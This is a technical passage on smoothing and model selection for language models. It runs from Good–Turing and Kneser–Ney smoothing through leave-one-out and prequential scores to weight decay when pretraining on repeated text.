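This is the Good–Turing formula. According to *Language Modeling* (2016), a chapter of university course notes, Turing invented the method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher. I. J. Good published it in 1953, with a proof that assumes words occur independently of one another and asks how often the words seen r times in one text will occur in a second. Ney and Essen (1993), in *Estimating 'small' probabilities by leaving-one-out*, derived it from the leave-one-out likelihood instead. (The derivation is slightly approximate, since leaving out an occurrence also changes two of the numbers nᵣ by one.)

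Take a text of 19 words in which ten different words occur once, three occur twice and one occurs three times. The formula passes each group's share of the text down to the group seen one time fewer:

- The words seen once make up 10/19 of the text, so the unseen words together get 10/19.
- The words seen twice make up 6/19, which goes to the ten words seen once. Each gets 0.6/19.
- The word seen three times makes up 3/19, which goes to the three words seen twice. Each gets 1/19.

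Nothing is left for the commonest word, which gets a probability of zero.

Maximizing the objective sets p₃ to zero. No word occurs four times, so no omitted occurrence leaves three others behind, and any probability given to p₃ would be taken from terms that affect the objective. A new text that contains the most common word then has a log score of minus infinity. Maximum likelihood has the same problem with unseen words, but here it affects the word with the most evidence. Gaps in the counts also produce zeros, so if some words occur twice but none occurs three times, every word seen twice gets probability zero.

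Good's remedy was to draw a smooth curve through the numbers nᵣ and use the curve's values in the formula. *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) offers a simple version, which Chen calls effective. Another remedy is to apply the formula only to small counts, for which nᵣ is large and reliable, and to leave larger counts nearly unchanged. Katz smoothing, widely used in speech recognition, applies the formula to counts up to about five. Both remedies require a choice that the leave-one-out score does not determine.

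### Discounting every count

Ney and Essen proposed three more rigid models to avoid the problems of the formula. One is constrained, and in the other two a single number controls how much probability moves from seen words to unseen ones. Ney, Essen and Kneser (1995), in *On the estimation of 'small' probabilities by leaving-one-out*, applied the same models to German as well as English.

Linear discounting multiplies the relative frequency of every seen word by 1 − α and gives a total probability of α to the unseen words. The n₁ words that occur once become unseen when they are left out, so each contributes log α to the leave-one-out score, ignoring terms that do not depend on α. Each of the other N − n₁ occurrences contributes log(1 − α). The score is highest at α = n₁/N, which gives unseen words the same total probability as Good–Turing. But linear discounting reduces the frequencies of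 common words by the same percentage as those of rare words, although the frequencies of common words are already accurate.

Absolute discounting subtracts a constant b, between 0 and 1, from the count of every seen word. The reasoning is that a word seen r times in one text will probably occur about r times in another of the same length, give or take one, so a correction larger than one makes little sense. As a function of b, the leave-one-out score is

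n₁ log b + the sum, over r from 2 upwards, of r nᵣ log(r − 1 − b),

plus a constant. The first term rises with b, because a larger discount leaves more for unseen words. The other terms fall. No simple formula gives the exact maximum, but the term for r = 2 is the most sensitive to b. Keeping only that one gives

b = n₁ / (n₁ + 2n₂).

For the 19-word text this is 10/16, or 0.625. Including the omitted terms lowers b slightly, to its exact optimum of 0.59. The table shows the results as adjusted counts, which are the probabilities multiplied by 19.

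| Times seen | Number of words | Good–Turing | Linear discounting | Absolute discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unseen words, total | 10 | 10 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.42 | 2.375 |

Absolute discounting is much more accurate than add-one smoothing for common words. The course notes give the example of 56 million words of English in which "the" occurs 3,579,493 times. Add-one smoothing implies that another sample of that size would contain it only 3,570,938 times, which is 8,555 fewer. Absolute discounting lowers the original count by less than one.

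The notes also compare the methods with real held-out counts, using a tenth of the text for training and another tenth for checking. Words seen often in the first part occur about equally often in the second. Words seen only a few times occur slightly less often, as a small constant discount implies. For word pairs, absolute discounting predicts counts almost indistinguishable from the held-out ones.

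### Sharing out the probability of unseen pairs

A discount determines the total probability of the unseen pairs, but not how that total is divided among them. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, consider a training text that contains neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou". Good–Turing gives the two pairs equal probability, although "the" is far more common than "thou". The usual solution is a fallback distribution, which divides the probability according to how common the second word is by itself.

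A word's overall frequency can also be misleading. In text from the University of Notre Dame, "Dame" is common but almost always follows "Notre", so it should be a very unlikely successor to "therizinosaur", the course notes' example of a word with few recorded successors.

Maximising the leave-one-out score gives a better fallback. Leaving out one occurrence of a pair makes it unseen only if the pair occurs exactly once, so only those pairs test the fallback. If "Notre Dame" occurs 500 times, the model predicts each omitted occurrence from the other 499 and hardly needs the fallback. The score is therefore highest when a word's fallback probability is roughly proportional to the number of pairs that end in it and occur exactly once. Kneser–Ney smoothing is based on this idea. The version in the course notes counts every different word that precedes "Dame", however often the pair occurs,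 so "Dame" gets a count of one instead of 500. Later comparisons consistently ranked Kneser–Ney and its variants above the other methods.

### Has the smoothing been derived?

Leave-one-out estimation yields much of what textbooks present as separate rules. Optimizing the leave-one-out score gives unseen words some probability without a separate rule requiring it. It also sets the size of the discount and suggests a fallback that people had not been using.

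Good–Turing has, by construction, the highest leave-one-out score of all the rules that depend only on a word's count. With the probabilities in the table, it scores 3.2 log units higher than absolute discounting on the 19-word text. Yet absolute discounting predicts new text better, because it gives the most common word a sensible probability. Switching to it is a form of regularisation, even without an added penalty, because the modeller accepts a lower score on the training objective to get better predictions on new text.

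The cause is the number of free parameters. Good–Turing has a separate probability for every count that occurs. Each probability depends on thousands of words when the count is small but only one or two when it is large, so leave-one-out estimates the probabilities for small counts reliably and overfits those for large counts. Absolute discounting has one parameter, which nearly all the rare words help to determine, so the leave-one-out score is a safe way to choose it. For word counts, then, the stronger form of the claim holds for the amount of smoothing but not for its shape.

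### Sorting words into classes

Rare pairs are less of a problem if similar words share their counts. A class model puts words such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" into one class, predicts the class of the next word from the class of the previous word, and then predicts the word from its class:

p(w after v) = p(class of w after class of v) × p(w within its class).

With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a model of word pairs has 400 million probabilities to estimate. Grouping the words into 1,000 classes reduces this to about a million.

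A program can find the classes by moving one word at a time to whichever class most improves some criterion. Ueberla (1994), in *An Extended Clustering Algorithm for Statistical Language Models*, writes out two such criteria. Let N(g, h) be the number of times that a word of class h follows a word of class g, and let N(g) and N(h) be the totals for each class in first and second position. The maximum likelihood criterion is

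the sum of N(g, h) log N(g, h) over all pairs of classes
− the sum of N(g) log N(g) − the sum of N(h) log N(h).

Splitting a class never lowers this criterion. It is highest when every word has a class of its own, which is the original word-pair model. Kneser and Ney (1993), in *Improved clustering techniques for class-based statistical language modelling*, point out that anyone who uses it has to fix the number of classes in advance. They replaced it with a leave-one-out criterion that uses absolute discounting:

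the sum of N(g, h) log(N(g, h) − 1 − b) over pairs of classes seen more than once
+ s log(b(k − 1)/(u + 1))
− the sum of N(g) log(N(g) − 1) − the sum of N(h) log(N(h) − 1).

Here s is the number of class pairs seen exactly once, k the number seen at all and u the number never seen.

In the first line, the 1 is the omitted occurrence and b is the discount. Together they lower the contribution of a frequent class pair by about 1 + b, whatever its count. Rarer pairs lose more, so with b = 0.75, a pair seen twice loses 4.2.

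The second line covers class pairs seen once, which contribute nothing to the maximum likelihood criterion because log 1 is zero. Under leave-one-out, such a pair is unseen when the model predicts it, so it gets only a share of the discounted probability. If 100,000 of the million possible pairs of 1,000 classes occur, each pair seen once contributes log 0.083, or −2.5. A program that divides the words into more classes produces more of these pairs.

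The last line has the opposite effect, because subtracting 1 inside the logarithms raises the contribution of each of the two sums by about 1 per class.

If b were zero and every class pair were frequent, the change of criterion would add a penalty of one unit for each class pair and remove two units for each class. For G classes the net penalty is G² − 2G. Apart from a constant, this is the number of free parameters in the class model, so the criterion includes Akaike's correction without an explicit parameter count, as Stone's proof suggests it should. The discount adds a further b to the penalty for each class pair.

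A small example shows how this limits the number of classes. Suppose a text contains 400 word pairs, and splitting its single class into two equal halves gives class-pair counts of 110, 90, 90 and 110. Because the counts are slightly uneven, the split raises the maximum likelihood criterion by 2.0. But it lowers the leave-one-out criterion by 1.3 when b = 0.75, so the single class is better by that criterion. If the counts were 120, 80, 80 and 120, they would be uneven enough for the split to raise both criteria.

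The second criterion can therefore set the number of classes, and Kneser and Ney report that their algorithm finds this number together with the classes. They tested it on 1.1 million words of English and 100,000 words of German. The classes it found reduced perplexity by more than 10% compared with a word-pair model. Perplexity is e to the power of minus the average log score per word. It can be read as the effective number of equally likely choices for each word, and lower is better.

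Ueberla's experiments are a weaker test of this, because he limited the number of classes beforehand. The algorithm's running time grows with the square of that limit. On about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, perplexity fell from 746 with a limit of 10 classes to 394 with a limit of 320, and a faster version of the algorithm brought it to about 350 with a limit of 1,000. Perplexity was still falling as the limit rose, so the limit probably determined the number of classes more than the criterion did. In another paper that year, *On Using Selectional Restriction in Language Models for Speech Recognition*, he set the limit at 50 to save computing time.

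He also fixed b at 0.75, which Kneser and Ney had suggested based on trials. Ideally, he notes, the program would recalculate b as n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂) for each classification, but that would take too long. The method therefore has a hand-set hyper-parameter that it could in principle do without. Although b is meant for smoothing, it also affects how strongly the method penalizes extra classes, because each class pair adds a penalty of about 1 + b.

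The class models predicted well when training text was scarce. Ueberla compared them with a standard word-pair model on 2.3 million words of held-out text, allowing up to 2,000 classes for each position. The table shows the perplexities.

| Words of training text | Standard word-pair model | Class model |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1,130 | 831 |
| 350,000 | 373 | 324 |
| 8.5 million | 190 | 188 |
| 40 million | 159 | 172 |

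With 40 million words, many word pairs occur often enough to estimate their probabilities directly, and forcing words to share a class hides real differences between them. A criterion that could determine the number of classes should therefore have produced more classes.

### Held-out and deleted interpolation

Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer had been using held-out text to control smoothing since 1980. Their held-out interpolation is the method that Jurafsky and Martin describe, a mixture of estimates from longer and shorter contexts with weights fitted to a reserved part of the text. For word pairs,

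p(w after v) = λ × relative frequency of w after v + (1 − λ) × overall probability of w.

Deleted interpolation uses all of the text both to count word frequencies and to fit the weights. The modeller divides the text into parts, fits the weights on each part in turn using frequencies counted from the other parts, and then averages the results. If each deleted part is a single word, the method becomes leave-one-out.

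Frequent contexts should have a larger λ than rare ones, because their relative frequencies are more reliable. A separate λ for every context would require too many parameters, so modellers group contexts with similar counts and give each group one λ. Chen and Goodman found that the minimum size of these groups can affect performance considerably and that the best value depends on the amount of training text. They tuned it on held-out data, so the method still had a hyper-parameter in addition to the λ weights.

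The leave-one-out version of the calculation resembles the modified expectation-maximisation algorithm for density models. For each omitted word, the program calculates the fraction of its predicted probability that came from the overall frequencies, and the average of these fractions becomes the new value of 1 − λ. A word seen only once in a context has no occurrences left there when it is omitted, so its fraction is always 1. If a context occurs 20 times and 12 of the words that follow it appear there only once, 1 − λ is at least 0.6. *Linear interpolation*, a page of a 1997 handbook, notes that words seen once dominate the estimate.

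Chen and Goodman found that fitting the weights by deleting one word at a time did significantly worse than fitting them on separate held-out text. They tested both methods on news text and on the Brown corpus, a varied collection of American English. Chen explains the result by saying that language is "clumpy", meaning that a word that has just occurred is more likely to occur again soon. When a program deletes one word from the middle of an article, the rest of the article still contains the names and phrases that make the word easy to predict. The training data gives no such help with words in a separate text, or in the texts on which people will use the model. Fitting the weights by deleting single words therefore puts too much emphasis on the longer context. Dependence between observations also makes leave-one-out scores less reliable for other kinds of data.

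Chen found a related error in the Good–Turing formula, which predicts that unseen words will make up a share n₁/N of new text. He tested this for the words that follow a given context, using a million words of news text. For contexts with plenty of data, the true share levelled out well above the prediction. Clumpiness would explain this too, because a rare word that occurs at all tends to occur several times, which lowers n₁, the number of words seen exactly once.

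Chen and Goodman suspected that deleting larger chunks would remove most of the disadvantage, but did not test this. Their comparison also favoured held-out interpolation, because they gave it about 50,000 extra words for fitting the weights, even when the training text was no longer than that. A modeller with so little text would have had to take those words out of the training data. The argument for held-out text is stronger for large collections, where a small reserved portion is enough to fit the few weights and deleting every word in turn takes much longer.

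### A guarantee for any sequence

Good's proof assumes that words are independent, and even cross-validation assumes that the two parts of a text come from the same source. In *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, Fogel and Feder (2025) ask what a forecaster can guarantee without assuming anything about the source of the data.

They consider a fixed sequence of N observations y₁, ..., y_N, each of which is one of m symbols. The forecaster has to predict each observation from all the others. Its rival is the best single distribution chosen with the whole sequence in view, which gives each symbol its relative frequency. The leave-one-out regret is the average amount by which the rival's log score is higher:

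regret = (1/N) × the sum, over t from 1 to N, of log [rival's probability of y_t / forecaster's probability of y_t].

The aim is to make the regret small for the worst possible sequence. Fogel and Feder prove that the lowest worst-case regret is (m − 1)/N, apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/N.

Add-one smoothing achieves this. If a symbol occurs v times, leaving out one occurrence reduces its count to v − 1, and adding 1 restores the original count. The forecaster therefore gives the symbol probability v/(N + m − 1), while the rival gives it v/N. The ratio of the two is the same for every symbol and every sequence, so the regret is exactly log(1 + (m − 1)/N), or about (m − 1)/N when N is much larger than m. For seven heads in ten tosses, it is log 1.1, or 0.095 per toss.

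No rule can do substantially better. To lower its regret on an all-zero sequence, a forecaster must give nonzero symbols less probability after seeing only zeros. It then loses more on sequences with a single nonzero symbol, unless it compensates by also predicting the zeros in those sequences more confidently. Fogel and Feder follow this trade-off through sequences with two, three and more nonzero symbols, and show that the forecaster eventually has to give some symbol a probability of zero, which makes its regret infinite.

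Over the whole sequence, the regret adds up to about m − 1, the number of free parameters in a distribution over m symbols, which is also the size of Akaike's correction. If the observations are random draws and the rival is the true distribution, the lowest possible regret is half as large, or (m − 1)/(2N) per symbol. This matches the half unit per parameter that a fitted model loses on new data in Akaike's derivation. Leave-one-out regret includes another half unit per parameter because the rival is fitted to the same sequence on which it is scored.

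Fogel and Feder extend the result to models that use inputs to sort observations into two groups, with a separate distribution for each. The regret is then at most about d log(N)/N, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can sort in every possible way. The regret goes to zero as N grows whenever d is finite, which is also the condition for learning such rules from random data. Forecasters based on two earlier criteria for arbitrary sequences fail on some of these problems. For example, if the rules allow exactly one input value to have the outcome 1, the regret of those forecasters on a sequence of zeros is log 2, however long the sequence is.

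Despite its guarantee, add-one smoothing predicts words poorly, as Chen and Goodman confirmed in their experiments, because m is so large. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs. In a text of 40 million pairs, add-one smoothing gives each omitted pair one eleventh of its relative frequency, which is a regret of 2.4 per pair. The guarantee is still optimal to leading order when N is much larger than m, but here N is only a tenth of m. A worst-case guarantee also has to cover sequences that look nothing like language. Absolute discounting does better on real text because it exploits the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare, which a worst-case guarantee cannot assume.

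### After word counts

According to *Basic (N-Gram) Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, models based on short word sequences were the state of the art from 1948 until the 2010s. Their main weakness, which no smoothing method could repair, was that they ignored everything before the last few words, while a word often depends on something much earlier in the text. Neural networks that learn to predict the next word from a long context have since replaced them. Some of the older methods remained in use for a while. *On Efficient Training of Word Classes* (Botros, Irie, Ney and colleagues, 2015) compared ways of sorting words into classes for use in these networks.

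## Scoring each item before learning from it

Leave-one-out predicts each observation from all the others, including those that came later. A forecaster who works through the data in order has only the earlier observations to go on. The sum of the log scores of such predictions is the prequential score, a name that Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, formed from "predictive" and "sequential":

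the sum, over i from 1 to n, of log p(observation i | observations 1 to i − 1).

Each item serves first as test data and then as training data. As with leave-one-out, no item is used to predict itself, and the modeller doesn't have to hold out a separate test set.

### Four tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. Before each toss, Laplace's rule, add-one smoothing for two outcomes, gives heads the probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). The four outcomes get the probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5. Their product is 0.05, so the prequential score is ln 0.05 = −3.00.

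The best coin chosen afterwards lands heads with probability 3/4 and gives the same sequence a probability of 0.105, so its log score is 0.75 higher than the forecaster's. The forecaster scores lower, without any penalty being subtracted, because it had to learn the coin's bias while predicting the tosses, whereas the best coin was chosen using all four tosses.

This loss can change which model is chosen. A fair coin has no parameter to learn and gives the sequence a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625. The biased coin has a higher likelihood, 0.105, but a forecaster who has to learn the bias gets only 0.05, so the fair coin has the better prequential score. If 30 of 40 tosses are heads, Laplace's rule, which learns the bias, beats the fair coin by 3.5 log units.

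Maximum likelihood would score minus infinity here, because after two heads it gives tails a probability of zero.

### The marginal likelihood

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole data set into predictions:

p(y₁, ..., yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × ... × p(yₙ | y₁, ..., yₙ₋₁).

For a Bayesian model, the left side is the marginal likelihood, and each factor on the right is the model's prediction of one observation after updating on the earlier ones. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the model's prequential score. A Bayesian who starts with all biases equally likely predicts by Laplace's rule, and the average of p³(1 − p) over all p from 0 to 1 is indeed 0.05. The order of the tosses doesn't change the product. If the tail comes first, it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 0.05.

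Akaike's derivation implies that a model fitted to i observations loses about half a log unit per parameter over i new ones, or 1/(2i) on the next one. Adding up these losses over a data set gives roughly ½ ln n per parameter. When three quarters of the tosses are heads, the gap between Laplace's rule and the best coin is 0.7 after 4 tosses, 1.8 after 40 and 2.9 after 400. Akaike's penalty stays at 1, because AIC and leave-one-out estimate how well a model predicts once it has seen nearly all the data. The prequential score also includes the losses on earlier predictions, made from less data. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates the log marginal likelihood by subtracting ½ ln n per parameter from the maximum log likelihood.

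A modeller can also choose a hyper-parameter by maximising the prequential score. In the earlier example with seven heads in ten tosses, the leave-one-out score was highest with a = 8 added to each count. The prequential score is highest at about a = 7.5. Both values give heads a probability of 0.58.

### Code length

The prequential score also measures how far a model can compress the data. A good code stores an outcome of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. With Laplace's rule, the four tosses take 1 + 0.58 + 2 + 0.74 = 4.32 bits. The message doesn't need to include the coin's bias, because the receiver can decode the first toss, update the rule as the sender did, and then decode the second.

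Encoding the data with the best coin would take only 3.25 bits, but the receiver would first have to know that the coin's bias is 3/4, and sending that number takes extra bits. Using the fair coin takes 4 bits and requires no further information. A model that has memorised its data saves no bits overall, because sending its parameters takes as many bits as sending the data would.

### Every size of held-out set

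Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved an exact link between these two methods, which come from different schools of statistics. Leave-p-out cross-validation holds out every possible set of p observations in turn, predicts each held-out observation from the remaining n − p, and averages the log scores. These averages, summed over p from 1 to n, equal the log marginal likelihood. The averages for the four tosses and Laplace's rule are as follows.

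| Tosses held out | Tosses used for training | Average log score per held-out toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.785 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.765 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.752 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.693 |

They add up to −3.00, the score calculated above. (The predictions get worse with training here because four tosses reveal too little about the coin to improve on calling it fair.)

The marginal likelihood is the same for every order of the data, so the proof can average over all orders. In a random order, the model predicts the observation in position i from a random set of i − 1 others, as cross-validation does with a training set of that size. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes the same average as choosing at random how many observations to leave out, and then which ones. With ten observations, a single integral accounts for all 1,023 possible held-out sets.

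Fong and Holmes also show that this works only for the log score. If a forecaster using Laplace's rule added up squared errors instead, the total for the same data would be 1.08 with the tail third and 1.10 with the tail first.

### The prior and the first predictions

As with Gaussian processes, the marginal likelihood is weakest in its early predictions. The first depends on the prior alone, and Fong and Holmes calculate that 10% of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. A modeller may not want to choose between models based on such predictions.

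They illustrate the danger with 100 points scattered around a straight line with a slope of 0.5. The candidate models are a constant, a line and a quadratic curve, and the prior on each coefficient other than the constant term is a bell curve centered on zero. The table shows the log scores for different widths of that prior. In the last two rows, the models first train on some of the points without being scored, and their scores on the rest are scaled up as if all 100 points had been scored.

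| Standard deviation of the prior | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | −158.8 | −155.6 | −156.1 |
| 1 | −158.8 | −156.3 | −157.8 |
| 100 | −158.8 | −160.8 | −166.9 |
| 100, after training on 10 points | −153.8 | −150.9 | −152.3 |
| 100, after training on 50 points | −153.2 | −149.7 | −150.1 |

With the widest prior, the marginal likelihood is highest for the constant, which is the wrong model. Making the prior 100 times as wide spreads the first predictions over a range 100 times as large, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by about ln 100 = 4.6 for each coefficient. The fitted curves hardly change, because the 100 data points outweigh either prior. Modellers often choose a wide prior so that it will have little influence, but here its width determines which model is selected.

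Preparatory training removes the problem, but also much of the protection against overfitting. The line's lead over the quadratic shrinks from 6.1 to 1.4 after training on 10 points and to 0.4 after 50, because most of the penalty on the useless coefficient came from the early predictions, which are now discarded. The modeller also has to choose how many predictions to discard. Fong and Holmes suggest scoring the last 90% or the last half as defaults, and accept that the choice depends on the situation.

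### Training a neural network in one pass

A large neural network has too many parameters to average over or to refit for each observation. Instead, the training program works through the data in batches. For each batch it computes the loss, which is minus the average log score, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

If every batch appears only once, the loss computed before each step is a held-out loss, because the batch has not yet influenced the parameters that predict it. The covariance in the optimism formula is therefore zero. The negative sum of these losses is the prequential score of the whole training procedure. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), developers trained most early large language models for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data.

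Single-pass training uses each batch only once, so the loss measured on a batch before the network learns from it is an unbiased estimate of the network's current loss on new data from the same source. The training steps also point, on average, in the direction that lowers this loss. Memorising a batch does not lower the loss measured later, because no batch is repeated.

The steps can still be too large. Suppose a program estimates a mean by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. If the fraction is 1, the estimate is always the latest observation, and the expected squared error on the next one is twice the noise variance. If the fraction is 0.1, the expected squared error settles at 1.05 times the noise variance. Measuring the loss before each step reveals this difference, but the steps do not correct the fraction, which remains a hyper-parameter. In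 Stone's terms, each step improves one fixed set of parameter values, not the procedure that produces them.

The guarantee also depends on the batches being new. If a collection contains several copies of an article, the network trains on that article several times in a single pass. The total includes the network's poor early predictions, so it understates how well the finished network predicts.

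Experiments support the main prediction, that regularisation helps little in a single pass. Weight decay, the usual form in language models, shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero at every step, much as the penalty in ridge regression does. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), single-pass models gained nothing from weight decay and learned faster without it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) raised weight decay from the customary 0.1 to 1.0 and got a worse single-pass loss at every computing budget.

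### Learning from the context

Language models can also learn without changing their parameters. A model can often solve a problem after reading a few similar solved examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) attributes this ability to the training objective. Each training sequence acts as a small data set. The network reads the first items, forms a prediction rule in its internal activations, and is scored on its prediction of the next item before reading it. The total loss on the sequence is the prequential code length of that small data set.

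A rule that overfitted the first five items would predict the sixth badly, so training on many sequences pushes the network towards a procedure that learns well from little data. Stone found that held-out scores differ from likelihood when the candidate is a procedure rather than a fixed distribution, as it is here.

Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that such training minimises both the errors of the learned rule and its complexity. Their argument is less rigorous about complexity, because a short prequential code shows that some short description of the data exists but does not measure how simple the network's rule is. The receiver also needs the learner, which could have memorised the data, so the argument requires many different data sets.

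To test it, they trained networks on three families of artificial problems: noisy linear relationships with three inputs, sums of three sine waves, and the code-breaking game Mastermind. One version of each network predicted the next item. A control version had the same design but predicted an item already in its context, so it was trained to fit data it had already seen. They made both versions compress the context into a short summary so that the control couldn't look up the answer.

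With few examples in the context, the next-item version predicted new items better in all three families. The gap was small for straight lines and larger for sine waves and Mastermind. With many examples the gap disappeared, as one would expect, since overfitting matters less with more data. In another test, the networks had to express their rules as polynomials. With 15 points from a line or a cubic curve, the control used higher powers that the true curve did not contain, while the next-item version kept their coefficients small.

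When Elmoznino and colleagues trained a network only on the second half of each sequence, it predicted worse overall and was pushed less strongly towards simple rules. Discarding early predictions makes the marginal likelihood less sensitive to the prior, but those same predictions train a network not to overfit.

They also trained an ordinary network from scratch on each problem by gradient descent. In-context learning did better with little data, even when the ordinary network had standard regularisation. This comparison is less fair, because the in-context learner had already been trained on many problems of the same family. With plenty of data the ordinary network did as well as the in-context learner, and on Mastermind it did better.

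A model trained on a good objective can still learn poorly. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was given a description of Mastermind and some examples. It predicted worse than a small network trained on the game, and worse than a rule that used the frequencies of the answers so far as its predictions. Next-word training had given GPT-4 a procedure that suited its training text but did not carry over to this game.

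### Fresh and reused images

Once training returns to a batch, the loss before the step is no longer a held-out loss. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020), an early study of image recognition, suggested that this might matter little. It compared networks trained on 50,000 images 100 times each with identical networks trained on 5 million images once. A model trained on a standard set of small photographs generated the images, because no real collection of that kind was large enough.

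Both kinds of training took the same number of steps. The networks' errors on new images stayed close until nearly all the reused images were classified correctly, when the comparison stopped. Across 500 randomly chosen network designs, the two kinds of training often produced final errors within three percentage points of each other. A similar test with photographs of dogs and birds gave comparable results.

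Nakkiran and colleagues proposed splitting a model's error on new data into two parts: the error it would have after the same number of training steps on fresh data, and the extra error from reusing data. If the extra error is small, a design that predicts well after training on limited data is one that learns fast on fresh data. Convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, beat networks without that structure both when training reuses limited data and when it uses fresh data.

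The result depends partly on the score, which was one minus the probability given to the right answer and so could never exceed 1. The log score puts no limit on the penalty for confident mistakes, which overfitted networks tend to make. Studies of language models use the log score, and they have found that reusing data leads to much worse scores.

### What a repeated word is worth

Reusing training text became a practical concern because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the computing used to train language models grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%.

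In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of several sizes on fresh and repeated text and measured how much fresh text would have given the same improvement as the repeated text. A token (a word or piece of a word) in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, so the first repetition did little harm. The value then fell, and after about four to ten passes repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average. It took more passes to fall that far when the models trained on more tokens per parameter.

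The extra loss from repetition was roughly proportional to

(number of passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

With a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When repeated runs could be compared with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter of them ended with a higher loss. Both results are what one would expect from overfitting. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion from a mathematical analysis of linear regression.

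The loss depends on more than the number of passes. Chai and Xiong found that, with all the counts held equal, replaying one portion of the text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents also raised it. These findings matter for collections that developers describe as single-pass but that contain many copies of some documents.

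### How much regularisation had to return

Kim and colleagues trained their models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the loss rose when they made too many passes over the data or used too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the weight decay along with the number of passes and the learning rate, larger models always did better. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for the two larger sizes, which is 8 to 32 times the usual value.

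The best loss under the customary setting was 3.75. Strong weight decay lowered it to an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large model, and averaging the predictions of many such models lowered it to 3.17. Both estimates are extrapolations from curves fitted to four model sizes. The gain is also large without extrapolation, since the customary recipe would have needed about twice as much text to match the regularised 1.4-billion-parameter model.

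Other groups found the same on different data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens, and stronger weight decay cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), a weight decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting, and results improved steadily as it was raised to 0.5, the highest value tested.

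Lovelace and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off by fitting a formula for the loss at each of four strengths of weight decay, with a separate term for the damage from repeating data. The table applies their formulas to two models: one with 100 million parameters trained once on 2 billion fresh tokens, and one with 500 million parameters trained eight times on the same 100 million tokens.

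| Weight decay | Loss with fresh text | Loss with repeated text | Part due to repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.23 | 3.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.59 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 3.35 | 3.43 | 0.25 |
| 3.0 | 3.91 | 3.58 | 0.03 |

The weakest weight decay is best for fresh text, but a value ten times as strong is best for repeated text, and increasing it further does more harm than good. Actual training runs confirmed this pattern. On 250 million unique tokens with a large computing budget, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for 0.1, when each used the model size and number of passes that its formula recommended.

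Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, used such results to derive a rule for setting the weight decay in advance. In their fit, the best weight decay rises by 58% when the number of passes doubles and by 32% when the model size doubles, and it falls by 45% when the amount of unique text doubles. They fitted the rule only to runs with at least two passes, but, like the single-pass results, it shows that a model needs less regularisation when more of the text is new.

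These experiments show where the stronger form of the claim stops being true. In a single pass over fresh text, the training loss is always computed on text the model hasn't yet learned from, and extra weight decay makes the model worse. Once the text repeats, the same loss measures fit to text the model has already seen, and weight decay becomes necessary again. The weaker form still holds, because every group used loss on held-out text to judge how strong the penalty should be.

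Xu and colleagues also trained their models on copies of the text with random words masked, which makes exact memorisation harder. On top of strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317. Overfitting also depends on the type of network. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data.

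Hundreds of passes over the same data can still improve predictions if they produce many models instead of one. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained heavily regularised models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Averaging eight separate models, each trained for 32 passes, gave a loss of 3.048. With the same total of 256 passes, they saved 128 versions of the model along two training runs and trained most of them partly to imitate the version before. A weighted average of these versions lowered the loss to 3.003. They chose the weights by maximising the log score on text that none of the versions had trained on. Some versions that predicted poorly on their own received large weights because they corrected the others' mistakes.

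## Noise, repeated use and dependence in held-out scores

Held-out scores, such as the losses used to choose the weight decay, measure predictive performance only if the held-out set is large enough and the modeller has not already used it to make choices. Its items must also be independent of the training data and resemble the data on which people will use the model.

### How noisy a held-out score is

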